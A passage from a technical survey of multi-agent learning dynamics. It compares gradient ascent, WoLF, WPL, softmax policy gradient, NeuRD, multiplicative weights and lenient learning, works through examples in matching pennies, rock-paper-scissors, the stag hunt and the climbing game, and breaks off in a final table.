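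Singh and colleagues proved that in every game of this size, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the agents' average payoffs converge to those of one. Matching pennies is an example of the second case. The row agent's expected payoff is 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). As the policies move around a circle, x − 1/2 and y − 1/2 follow a cosine and a sine, whose product averages zero over a full turn. The average payoff is therefore exactly 1/2, the same as at the equilibrium.

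This guarantee is weaker than convergence, since the payoff on the largest circle swings between 0.25 and 0.75. With finite steps, the guarantee holds only if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a constant step size of 0.01, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 6.5 percent per revolution until the policies reach the edge of the policy space.

### One gradient at several speeds

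*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) compares the mean dynamics of six algorithms. In two-action games, the dynamics all contain the same gradient g, multiplied by a speed factor that differs between algorithms.

| Algorithm | Rate of change of x | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | αg | Cycles |
| Win or Learn Fast (WoLF) | α_min g when winning, α_max g when losing | Spirals inwards |
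| Weighted Policy Learner (WPL) | α(1 − x)g if g > 0, αxg if g < 0 | Spirals inwards |
| Cross learning | αx(1 − x)g | Cycles |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | αx(1 − x)[g/T − ln(x/(1 − x))] | Spirals inwards |
| Regret minimisation | αx(1 − x)g/(1 − α(1 − x)g) if g > 0, αx(1 − x)g/(1 + αxg) if g < 0 | Looks the same as Cross learning |

The entropy term in frequency-adjusted Q-learning is the only added term that does not contain g. The regret-minimising algorithm in the table reduces each action's weight in proportion to how much less it earned than the best action. When the steps are small, the denominators in this algorithm's equation are close to 1, so the equation reduces to the replicator equation.

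With more than two actions, gradient ascent and the replicator equation also use different averages. Suppose three actions have payoffs 3, 2 and 1, and a policy plays them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Gradient ascent subtracts the unweighted mean payoff, 2, from each payoff, so the probabilities change at rates of +1, 0 and −1. The replicator equation subtracts the policy's expected payoff, 2.7, and multiplies each difference by the action's probability. The resulting rates are +0.24, −0.07 and −0.17, so the second action's probability falls.

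Bloembergen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents can observe. Gradient ascent treats all actions as if the agent sampled them equally often, which requires knowing the payoffs of actions the agent doesn't play. A Cross learner gets information about an action only as often as it plays that action.

### Turning cycles into spirals

In matching pennies, a speed factor that depends only on an agent's own policy, such as x(1 − x), changes the shape of the orbits but leaves them closed, so the policies keep cycling. They spiral only if the speed also depends on whether the agent is moving towards the equilibrium or away from it.

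*Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) introduced WoLF, which does this with two step sizes, a small one while the agent is winning and a large one while it is losing. An agent is winning if its current policy x earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy x* would. The difference between the two payoffs is (x − x*)g, which is positive if x is above x* and rising or below x* and falling, so a winning agent is always moving away from the equilibrium.

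At any point in the cycle, one agent is moving slowly away from the equilibrium while the other moves quickly back towards it. Each quarter turn therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(α_min/α_max), and a full turn multiplies it by (α_min/α_max)². If α_max is twice α_min, the distance falls by three quarters per turn. If only one agent uses WoLF and the other uses gradient ascent with a constant step size, the distance falls by half per turn.

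Defining winning as earning more than the agent would if both agents played the equilibrium can lead to the wrong step size. In a test game called the tricky game, the row agent earns 0 or 3 from its first action and 1 or 2 from its second, depending on the column agent's action, and both agents mix evenly in equilibrium. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, the row agent earns 1.02. Its equilibrium policy would earn only 0.7 against this opponent, so by Bowling and Veloso's definition it is winning and should move slowly. The other test would classify it as losing, because 1.02 is less than the 1.5 it would earn in equilibrium, and it would take large steps away from the equilibrium.

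An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know its equilibrium policy, so a practical version of WoLF uses the average of the agent's past policies instead. This version fails to converge in the tricky game. *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdallah and Lesser, 2014; first published in 2008) proposed WPL to avoid this problem. A WPL agent needs only its own rewards. At x = 0.8 in matching pennies, its speed factor is 0.2 when x increases, away from the equilibrium, and 0.8 when x decreases towards it.

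The two factors are almost equal near the middle of the square, so the spiral tightens more and more slowly as the learners approach it. WPL learners that start 0.2 from the equilibrium are about 0.097, 0.064 and 0.048 away after one, two and three turns. Over the same turns, WoLF learners whose large steps are twice their small ones get to within 0.05, 0.0125 and 0.003.

WPL agents do not always move towards the equilibrium faster than away from it, although Abdallah and Lesser explain the algorithm's convergence this way. For example, if the equilibrium is at 0.9 and an agent is at 0.7, its speed factor is 0.3 towards the equilibrium and 0.7 away from it. In one of Abdallah and Lesser's examples, where the equilibrium is near the edge, WPL learners at first stray further from it than plain gradient ascent learners do.

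The evidence that WPL converges is mainly numerical. Abdallah and Lesser could not solve its equations exactly, so they placed the equilibrium at 100 different positions and computed paths from 157 starting points for each. All the paths converged. In simulations, WPL also converged in Shapley's game, a three-action relative of rock-paper-scissors in which WoLF variants had failed to converge.

### Gradient ascent on the logits

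Softmax policy gradient adjusts logits. In its standard sampled form, REINFORCE, an agent that plays action j and receives reward r changes its logits z as follows:

zⱼ ← zⱼ + αr(1 − xⱼ)

zᵢ ← zᵢ − αr xᵢ for every other action i.

Cross's rule makes these same changes, but to the probabilities. The averaging is therefore the same as before, and the expected change in zᵢ is αxᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄), where Rᵢ is the expected reward of action i and R̄ is the agent's average reward. The difference Rᵢ − R̄ is the action's advantage.

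A change in the logits still has to pass through softmax, which multiplies by the probability again. The growth rate of xᵢ is the change in its own logit minus the average change, weighted by the probabilities, and so

dxᵢ/dt = αxᵢ [xᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄) − Σ xⱼ²(Rⱼ − R̄)],

with the sum over all actions j. In the replicator equation, the term in brackets is simply Rᵢ − R̄. Garrido-Merchán lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, but since the small-step limit of multiplicative weights is the replicator equation, the match is only approximate.

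With two actions, the equation becomes

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²g,

which Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, also derive. The replicator equation is faster by a factor of 1/(2x(1 − x)). That factor is only 2 when the agent plays both actions equally often, but it becomes large near a pure policy.

Suppose the better action has probability 0.01, its payoff is 1 higher than the other action's, and α is 1. Its probability grows at the rate 0.0099 under the replicator equation and 0.000196 under softmax policy gradient, about 50 times more slowly. Reaching a probability of one half takes 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under policy gradient. From a starting probability of 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 506. Doubling policy gradient's step size would make the two rules equally fast at a probability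 of one half, but policy gradient would still be about 25 times slower at a probability of 0.01.

Sampling also makes this slow progress uneven. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on the probability of the chosen action and on how concentrated the policy is. If an agent plays two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, a given reward moves the logits about 100 times further after the rare action than after the common one. Improvement therefore comes in rare jumps, and a short run may contain none.

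A simple experiment can show which equation fits a program. The developer starts the agent many times at action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, with the same payoff advantage, and compares the average change after one update. The change at 0.5 should be about 25 times the change at 0.01 under the replicator equation, and about 640 times under softmax policy gradient.

The extra weighting also affects equally good actions. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the gradient favours whichever of them is already more common, whereas the replicator equation preserves the ratio between them. For example, two actions that pay 1 might start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a third that pays 0 with probability 0.5. When the third has fallen to 0.05, the first two are at 0.57 and 0.38 under the replicator equation,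 but at about 0.70 and 0.25 under the gradient. A trained policy may therefore strongly prefer one action over another that pays the same.

Some predictions of the replicator equation also hold for softmax policy gradient. With two actions, both equations always move the policy in the same direction, and softmax learners in matching pennies also follow closed orbits, on which 1/(x(1 − x)) + 1/(y(1 − y)) stays constant. Russell and colleagues cite a proof by Bernasconi and others that in symmetric games, evolutionarily stable strategies also attract nearby policies under softmax policy gradient. However, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that in a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs, the time-averaged policy converged to the equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under softmax policy gradient.

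### Natural gradient

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. An ordinary gradient on the logits treats every logit change of 1 as equally long, even though raising an action's logit by 1 takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.73 but from 0.01 only to 0.027. Natural gradient instead measures the change in the policy, defining the squared length of a small step as the sum of (dxᵢ)²/xᵢ over all actions. Statisticians call this the Fisher metric, and biologists call it the Shahshahani metric.

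The replicator equation follows in two lines. The best small step maximises its gain in reward, Σ Rᵢdxᵢ, minus half its squared length, while the changes dxᵢ add up to zero. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives Rᵢ − dxᵢ/xᵢ = λ, where λ is the same for all actions, so

dxᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ − λ).

These changes add up to zero only if λ is the average reward R̄. Substituting this value gives exactly the replicator equation, as Barzdukas and colleagues also show by working with the logits.

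With two actions, three ways of measuring a step therefore give three of the equations in this section. The last column shows the share of starting points from which two such learners end up hunting stag in the stag hunt.

| What the step length measures | Dynamics | Speed factor | At x = 0.5 | At x = 0.01 | Stag basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probabilities | Infinitesimal gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
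| Change in probabilities, relative to their size | Replicator equation | x(1 − x) | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 26% |
| Change in logits | Softmax policy gradient | 2x²(1 − x)² | 0.125 | 0.0002 | 30% |

From x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, the first two equations lead to hare and the third leads to stag. Under softmax policy gradient, the agent that starts at 0.8 gives up stag slowly enough for its partner's probability of playing stag to pass two thirds. The replicator equation therefore predicts the wrong equilibrium for a pair of softmax learners starting from this point.

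For a neural network, computing the natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. This takes a great deal of computation when the network is large.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues avoided the matrix by changing one line of the softmax policy-gradient algorithm. The ordinary update multiplies each action's advantage by the gradient of its probability with respect to the network's weights, whereas Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) uses the gradient of the action's logit and so doesn't differentiate through the softmax.

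If the agent stores a separate logit for each action, NeuRD changes each logit by the step size times that action's advantage. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, or Hedge, so small steps again give the replicator equation. In the example with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99 and rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are 0.99 and −0.01. With a step size of 1, NeuRD raises the better action's logit by 1 relative to the other, while an ordinary policy gradient update raises it by only about 0.02.

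In a neural network, a weight that changes one logit usually changes others too. NeuRD applies the natural gradient only at the softmax output and an ordinary gradient to the rest of the network, so the policy no longer follows the replicator equation exactly. NeuRD also needs an estimate of every action's value, including actions the agent rarely plays. Logits can grow without limit as advantages accumulate, so Hennes and colleagues block updates that would take a logit beyond a set threshold.

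They illustrated the problem with a version of matching pennies in which the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees what every action would have earned, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results. Regret here is how much less the learner earns than it would have by always playing tails. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted, while softmax policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

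Hennes and colleagues then added a useless third action, which forfeits the round and always loses 1. The regret of softmax policy gradient now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even though they tuned its step size separately for each game length. Hedge's regret stayed constant.

Suppose that at the moment of the switch the learner plays heads with probability 0.98 and the other two actions with probability 0.01 each. Tails now has a payoff of 1 and the other actions have a payoff of −1, so the average payoff is −0.98. The table gives the logit changes for a step size of 1.

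| Action | Advantage | Change under Hedge or NeuRD | Change under softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.0196 |
| Tails | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| Forfeit | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.0002 |

The gradient barely raises tails because the learner rarely plays it, and barely lowers heads because heads earns almost exactly the average. It also lowers forfeit less than heads, so forfeiting becomes more likely relative to heads. In a training run, this failure would appear as a long period of poor rewards after an opponent changes its behaviour, while the policy remains almost pure.

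Hennes and colleagues also tested NeuRD in three card games with hidden information. They measured the total the players could gain by switching to their best responses, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The games' sizes are given in information states, the situations a player can tell apart when choosing an action.

| Game | Information states |
|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 |
| Leduc poker | 936 |
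| Goofspiel with five cards | 2,124 |

NeuRD and softmax policy gradient both used networks with two layers and 128 hidden units, and each ran from 40 random initialisations. In some tests, the games' rewards changed sign every 330,000 training iterations, and the agents continued from their current policies. NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than softmax policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to it. NeuRD was also less sensitive to the strength of an entropy term that both algorithms used to stop their policies from cycling.

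In a test on Leduc poker, Hennes and colleagues stored the agents' logits in tables instead of networks and tried the same nine step sizes for both algorithms. NeuRD again came closer to equilibrium. Since the two programs differed only in the extra probability factor, this is the clearest evidence that the factor itself slows learning in games. However, the comparison was only with plain softmax policy gradient, and all three games are small.

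## Multiplicative weights and follow-the-regularized-leader

Multiplicative weights, or Hedge, is the algorithm that NeuRD carries over to neural networks. An agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of action i by exp(αRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current policy. The new policy is therefore

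xᵢ ← xᵢ exp(αRᵢ) / Σ xⱼ exp(αRⱼ).

The agent needs the payoff that every action would have earned, including the ones it didn't play. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs 1, 0 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175.

When the step size is small, exp(αRᵢ) is close to 1 + αRᵢ, and the sum is close to 1 + αR̄, where R̄ is the agent's average payoff. The change in xᵢ is then

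xᵢ(1 + αRᵢ)/(1 + αR̄) − xᵢ ≈ αxᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄),

which is α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In the example, the replicator equation predicts 0.535, 0.291 and 0.174.

### How the regularizer fixes the dynamics

Multiplying weights round after round gives the same policy as adding up each action's payoffs and applying softmax to the totals. Follow-the-regularized-leader generalises this. The agent keeps a running total Sᵢ for each action and plays the policy that maximises

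Σ xᵢSᵢ − h(x).

The function h, called the regularizer, is a penalty that is lowest for an even mixture. Without it, the agent would always play the leader, the action with the highest total.

With two actions, the best policy satisfies S₁ − S₂ = h′(x), where x is the probability of the first action and h′ is the slope of the penalty. The difference between the totals grows at the rate g, the first action's current payoff advantage. Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

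dx/dt = g/h″(x).

The learner changes its strategy slowly where the penalty curves sharply and quickly where it is nearly straight. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive the dynamics for several regularizers and any number of actions. With two actions, three of these regularizers give the following dynamics.

| Regularizer | Rate of change of x | Action that always earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ | x(1 − x)g | Its probability shrinks exponentially |
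| Squared distance, ½ Σ xᵢ² | g/2 while both actions are in use | It disappears in finite time |
| Log barrier, −Σ ln xᵢ | x²(1 − x)²g/(x² + (1 − x)²) | Its probability shrinks roughly like 1/t |

The first row is the replicator equation. In the second row, the agent plays the policy closest to its list of totals, which can give some actions zero probability. If three totals are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15, while the closest policy is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The resulting equation, the projection dynamics, subtracts the unweighted mean payoff of the actions in use, as gradient ascent on the probabilities does.

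However, the two methods bring back a dropped action at different times. Suppose the first of two actions earns 1 more than the second until time 5 and 1 less afterwards. A learner that starts with an even mixture and uses squared distance drops the second action at time 1. By time 5 the totals differ by 5, and the second action returns only when the gap has shrunk to 1, at time 9. Gradient ascent would bring it back immediately after time 5, because it keeps no totals. The learner's policy is the same at times 2 and 5, but a reversal at time 2 would have brought the second action back after one unit of time instead of four. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine what the learner does next. With an entropy regularizer it does, because the differences between the totals can be computed from the ratios of the probabilities.

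Dropping actions is also a problem for agents that see only the payoff of the action they play, because they get no new information about the payoff of an action with probability zero.

### What no regret guarantees

An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round, by comparison with the best single action in hindsight, goes to zero or below whatever the opponents do. For the replicator equation, the proof takes two lines. Dividing the equation by xᵢ gives

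d ln xᵢ/dt = Rᵢ − R̄.

Adding up the right-hand side over time gives the regret relative to action i, so this regret equals the increase in ln xᵢ. A probability can't exceed 1, so the increase is at most ln(1/xᵢ), with xᵢ evaluated at the starting policy. An agent that starts with three equally likely actions therefore never has a total regret above ln 3, or about 1.1. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a similar constant bound for other regularizers.

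Finite steps add a second term. If payoffs span a range of width w, multiplicative weights with n equally likely actions at the start has a total regret of at most

ln n/α + αw²T/8

after T rounds. With a constant step size, the average regret may therefore stay as high as αw²/8. Agents can avoid this by shrinking their steps in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the round, and their total regret then grows at most roughly like √T.

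When every agent has no regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. According to a theorem in *Sampling Equilibria* (2022), play averaged over T rounds is such an equilibrium up to an error equal to the highest average regret among the agents.

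In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents' average policies also approach a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of these policies is the total that the agents could gain by switching to their best responses. Because the two agents' payoffs cancel, it equals the sum of their average regrets.

In other games, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose two agents each choose one of two meeting places and earn 1 if they meet. Each can also claim a bonus of 0.1, whatever the other does. If they alternate between the places together and never claim the bonus, each earns 1 per round. The best fixed action, going to one place and claiming the bonus, would have earned an average of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per round. Neither agent has any regret, although claiming the bonus would have been better in every round. If a developer deployed each agent's average policy separately, the agents would meet only half the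 time.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that follow-the-regularized-leader agents eliminate every action that always earns less than another, so these agents would not keep refusing the bonus. The example shows that the no-regret property alone does not guarantee this.

Even so, these algorithms cannot reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2020) cites a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that rules this out for agents that learn without using each other's payoffs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for a central computer, which means we should not expect simple learners to find one quickly.

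### Why the policies circle in zero-sum games

The averages may converge while the policies themselves never do. Suppose a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium (x*, y*), in which both agents play every action with positive probability. The distance of the current policies from it can be measured by

D = Σ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ y*ⱼ ln(y*ⱼ/yⱼ),

the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. D is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

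Under the replicator equation, ln xᵢ grows at the rate Rᵢ − R̄. D therefore changes at a rate equal to the row agent's payoff minus what x* would earn against y, plus the column agent's payoff minus what y* would earn against x. The two current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two terms also cancel, because an interior equilibrium policy makes the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so x* always earns v and y* always earns −v. D is therefore constant, and policies that start away from the equilibrium can't approach it. In matching pennies, a constant D is equivalent to the constant product x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

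The second half of the proof shows that the policies return close to where they started. Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe each agent's state by the differences between its totals. These differences change at rates that depend only on the opponent's policy, so a region of starting points may change shape as it moves but keeps its volume. Because D is constant, the region stays within a bounded space, and a region of fixed volume that keeps moving in a bounded space must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. With two actions each, the paths are closed orbits, but with more actions a path may never repeat itself exactly.

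The result holds for every regularizer that Mertikopoulos and colleagues consider, even if the two agents use different ones, and for networks of agents whose pairwise games are zero-sum. If the game has no interior equilibrium, the agents first abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that always loses, they would abandon the fourth action and keep cycling through the other three. They converge only if the game's single equilibrium is pure.

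*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends recurrence to sequential games with hidden information. It also shows that learning can converge instead if the rewards include an added term that depends on the agent's own policy. The entropy term of Q-learning has the same effect in matching pennies, where it turns the orbits into inward spirals.

### Finite steps spiral outward

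Multiplicative weights takes steps of finite size, and these break the balance. In one step, each agent's part of D changes by

ln Σ xᵢ exp(αRᵢ) − α Σ x*ᵢRᵢ.

The terms proportional to α cancel between the agents as before. Each agent still contributes about α²/2 times the variance of its payoffs across its actions, weighted by its policy. Variance is never negative, so D rises at every step unless each agent's actions all have the same payoff.

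Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1, starting one agent at probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the other at 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25. After 2,000 steps, the distance from the equilibrium had grown from 0.036 to 1.20, and the first agent's probability of rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.138. This distance is D with the policy and the equilibrium swapped, and its maximum is about 2.2, reached when both agents play pure policies. The swap makes little difference at the start, where D is 0.038.

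With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the variance formula implies that D grows by a factor of about 1 + α²/3 per step near the equilibrium, where α is the step size. One cycle takes about 10.9/α steps.

| Step size | Steps per cycle | Steps until D doubles | Cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109 | 208 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 1,088 | 20,800 | 19 |

Smaller steps keep the policies near the predicted orbit for longer but don't stop the drift. Steps that shrink like 1/√t, the usual choice for achieving no regret, don't stop it either, because their squares add up to infinity.

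*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay reasonably close to the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that with random updates, play concentrates near pure combinations of actions. Yet in one of its experiments, with ten actions per agent, regret grew only about as fast as √t. So low regret is not evidence that the current policies are near an equilibrium.

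One remedy is the extragradient method, in which an agent takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the new point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. Garrido-Merchán compares this with ordinary gradient steps in a game where two agents choose numbers x and y and receive xy and −xy. Starting from x = y = 1, about 1.41 from the equilibrium at zero, 200 ordinary steps of size 0.1 increase the distance to 3.83, while the extragradient method reduces it to 0.52.

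### Measuring what the reward curve hides

If both agents in a zero-sum game have low average regret, each agent's average reward must be close to the value of the game. A smoothed reward curve therefore stays flat whether the policies are converging, circling or spiralling outward.

The latest policies and the average policies differ in exploitability. For the starting policies in Garrido-Merchán's run, each agent's best response is paper, which earns the first agent 0.10 and the second 0.15. The current payoffs cancel, so the exploitability is the sum, 0.25. It would be 0 at the equilibrium and 2 if both agents played pure policies. As the policies spiral outward, the exploitability of the latest ones tends to rise, while that of the averages stays low. The regret bound guarantees that after 2,000 steps the average policies have an exploitability of at most 0.12.

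| What the run is doing | Smoothed reward | Exploitability of latest policies | Exploitability of average policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging to equilibrium | Flat | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Circling at a fixed distance | Flat | Stays above zero | Falls to zero |
| Spiralling outward | Flat | Rises | Falls to a low level that depends on the step size |

The last checkpoint of a cycling run is therefore usually the wrong policy to keep. The extreme case is fictitious play, in which each agent plays the best response to the opponent's past frequencies. In matching pennies, every checkpoint is a pure action that an opponent could beat every time, but in Garrido-Merchán's run both agents had played heads with frequency 0.5025 after 20,000 steps, close to the equilibrium frequency of 0.5.

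Computing exploitability requires a best response to each policy. In a large game, a developer can train a new agent against the frozen policy, but this agent may miss the best response, so its gain is a lower bound on the best response's gain. Playing the latest policy against saved earlier ones takes less computation. If the policies are cycling, the latest will lose to some of the earlier ones, as a policy that favours rock loses to an earlier one that favoured paper.

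### Only strict equilibria attract

The volume argument also applies outside zero-sum games. If an interior equilibrium attracted all nearby paths, a small region of starting points around it would shrink to a point, but the region's volume, measured in differences between payoff totals, cannot change. Flokas and colleagues use this to prove that, in any finite game, no interior equilibrium can be both stable and attracting under continuous follow-the-regularized-leader.

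Some equilibria on the edge can attract even though volume is conserved. As an action dies out, its total falls ever further behind the others, so a region can keep its volume by stretching towards infinity while the policies converge. This happens at a strict equilibrium, such as both agents hunting stag. If an equilibrium on the edge still mixes some actions, Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to the actions it uses. The equilibrium is interior in this smaller game, so it cannot attract there either. They conclude that only strict equilibria can attract. This was already known for the replicator equation with separate populations, and they extend it to the other regularizers. For regularizers like entropy, which keep every action in use, they also prove that any attracting set, including a cycle, must contain a pure combination of actions.

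Flokas and colleagues conclude broadly that societies without a pure equilibrium do not stabilise themselves, even when their members learn effectively. The theorem supports this only for learners that weight all past payoffs equally. If agents gradually forget, as Q-learners do, volumes shrink and mixed outcomes can be attracting.

### Genes as learners

Without sexual reproduction, natural selection behaves like a single multiplicative-weights learner whose actions are whole genotypes, or complete combinations of gene variants (alleles). *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) argues that with sexual reproduction, each gene acts as a separate learner. Each gene's actions are its alleles, and all the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism.

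Chastain and colleagues model an infinite population that mates at random. Each individual has one copy of each gene and inherits it from either parent with equal probability. Selection is weak, so all fitness values lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small s. They assume that, under weak selection, recombination keeps the alleles of different genes statistically independent. Selection then multiplies an allele's share by its average fitness across its genetic partners and divides it by the population's average fitness. This update is multiplicative weights with step size s, in the version that uses the factor 1 + αRᵢ instead of exp(αRᵢ).

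Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, test the argument on an example with three alleles of one gene and two of another. The three alleles have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and average fitnesses of 0.7, 1.32 and 1, and the population average is 1.005. After one generation, their shares are 0.174, 0.328 and 0.498, exactly as the rule predicts, even though selection is strong. But the alleles of the two genes are no longer independent. The first alleles of the two genes now occur together in 9.4 percent of the population, whereas independence would give 8.8 percent.

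Because of such correlations, the population can diverge from a set of independent learners over many generations, even under weak selection. Meir and Parkes show that an exact match holds for the frequencies of single alleles if each gene's payoffs reflect the current correlations. The match does not extend to the frequencies of whole genotypes.

Meir and Parkes also dispute the idea that low regret explains what sexual reproduction achieves. Once a population settles at a pure equilibrium, it accumulates no further regret, even if that equilibrium is the worst local maximum of fitness. In their simulations with 1,000 random tables of fitness values, most populations did not reach the fittest genotype.

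*Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues do not show convergence. In *Making the most of potential*, Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021) prove that multiplicative weights converges in potential games, which include games where all players receive the same payoff. In the game between genes, average fitness rises each generation until the population reaches a local maximum.

Chastain and colleagues also hoped that evolution of this kind would preserve genetic diversity, and proved that random fitness tables have many equilibria in which a large fraction of the alleles survive. But these equilibria are mixed, so they are not attractors. Meir and Parkes cite a proof that the population ends up with a single genotype under weak selection.

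## Lenient learning in cooperative games

Like the genes in that game, learning agents that all receive the same payoff often fail to reach the best outcome. A common cause is relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer a safe but inferior action because the better one brings penalties when their partners miscoordinate.

### The climbing game

The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Its two agents have three actions each and always receive the same reward.

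| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best if both play *a*. But early in training, each agent's partner is still exploring. Against a partner that chooses at random, the row agent earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from *a*, −5.67 from *b* and 1.67 from *c*. The column agent also earns most from *c*. For *a* to become the row agent's best action, the column agent must choose it more than 61 percent of the time, assuming that agent divides its other choices evenly between *b* and *c*.

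In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the agents first settled on c, with a reward of 5. The row agent then discovered that b earned 6 against c, and the column agent followed it to b, which raised the reward to 7. They stayed there because the reward would fall if either agent switched alone. Claus and Boutilier proved that Q-learners reach an equilibrium in games with a shared reward if their step sizes and exploration decline suitably, but that equilibrium may not be the best one. Letting the agents observe each other's actions made little difference, since they still judged each action by how their partner was currently behaving.

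Agents can still learn the best combination of actions when those actions have a low average payoff against a random partner. In the penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, the agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, and 2 if both play b. If one plays a and the other c, they receive a penalty, and the other combinations earn 0. With a penalty of 10, b has the highest average against a random partner, 0.67 compared with 0 for a and c. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016), ordinary Q-learners nevertheless found one of the best combinations in 9,997 of 10,000 runs, compared with only 1,661 successful runs in the climbing game.

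Wei and Luke point out that when agents share a reward, relative overgeneralization can occur only if each agent has at least three actions. The stag hunt has a similar problem with only two actions, since hunting hare earns more on average against a partner who chooses at random. Two actions are enough because the rewards are not shared, so a failed hunt leaves only the stag hunter worse off.

### Learning from the highest of several rewards

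A lenient agent ignores some of the low rewards it receives while its partners are still learning. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) models a lenient agent that collects κ rewards for an action and learns only from the highest.

To find the expected value of that highest reward, suppose the partner's policy stays fixed while the agent collects the rewards. All κ rewards are at most r with probability P(reward ≤ r)^κ, and all are below r with probability P(reward < r)^κ. The highest equals r when the first of these events happens without the second, so the expected highest reward of action i is

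uᵢ = Σ r [P(reward ≤ r)^κ − P(reward < r)^κ],

with the sum over all the rewards that action i can give. The lenient replicator model uses uᵢ in place of the expected reward Rᵢ:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ − Σ xⱼuⱼ].

The same replacement works in the Q-learning equation and leaves its entropy term unchanged. When κ is 1, uᵢ is the ordinary expected reward.

In the climbing game, three rewards are enough to make a look best to both agents when their partners choose at random.

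| Action | Row agent, κ = 1 | Row agent, κ = 3 | Column agent, κ = 1 | Column agent, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.63 | −6.33 | 6.63 |
| b | −5.67 | 5.37 | −7.67 | 3.81 |
| c | 1.67 | 3.52 | 3.67 | 5.52 |

### The stag hunt under leniency

In the stag hunt, hare always earns 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability y, all κ stag rewards are 1 with probability (1 − y)^κ, and otherwise the highest is 4. The expected highest reward from stag is therefore 4 − 3(1 − y)^κ, which exceeds 3 when

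y > 1 − (1/3)^(1/κ).

The last column of the table gives the share of starting points from which two equally lenient agents end up hunting stag under the lenient replicator equation.

| Rewards collected (κ) | Stag looks better if the partner hunts it with probability above | Stag basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 26% |
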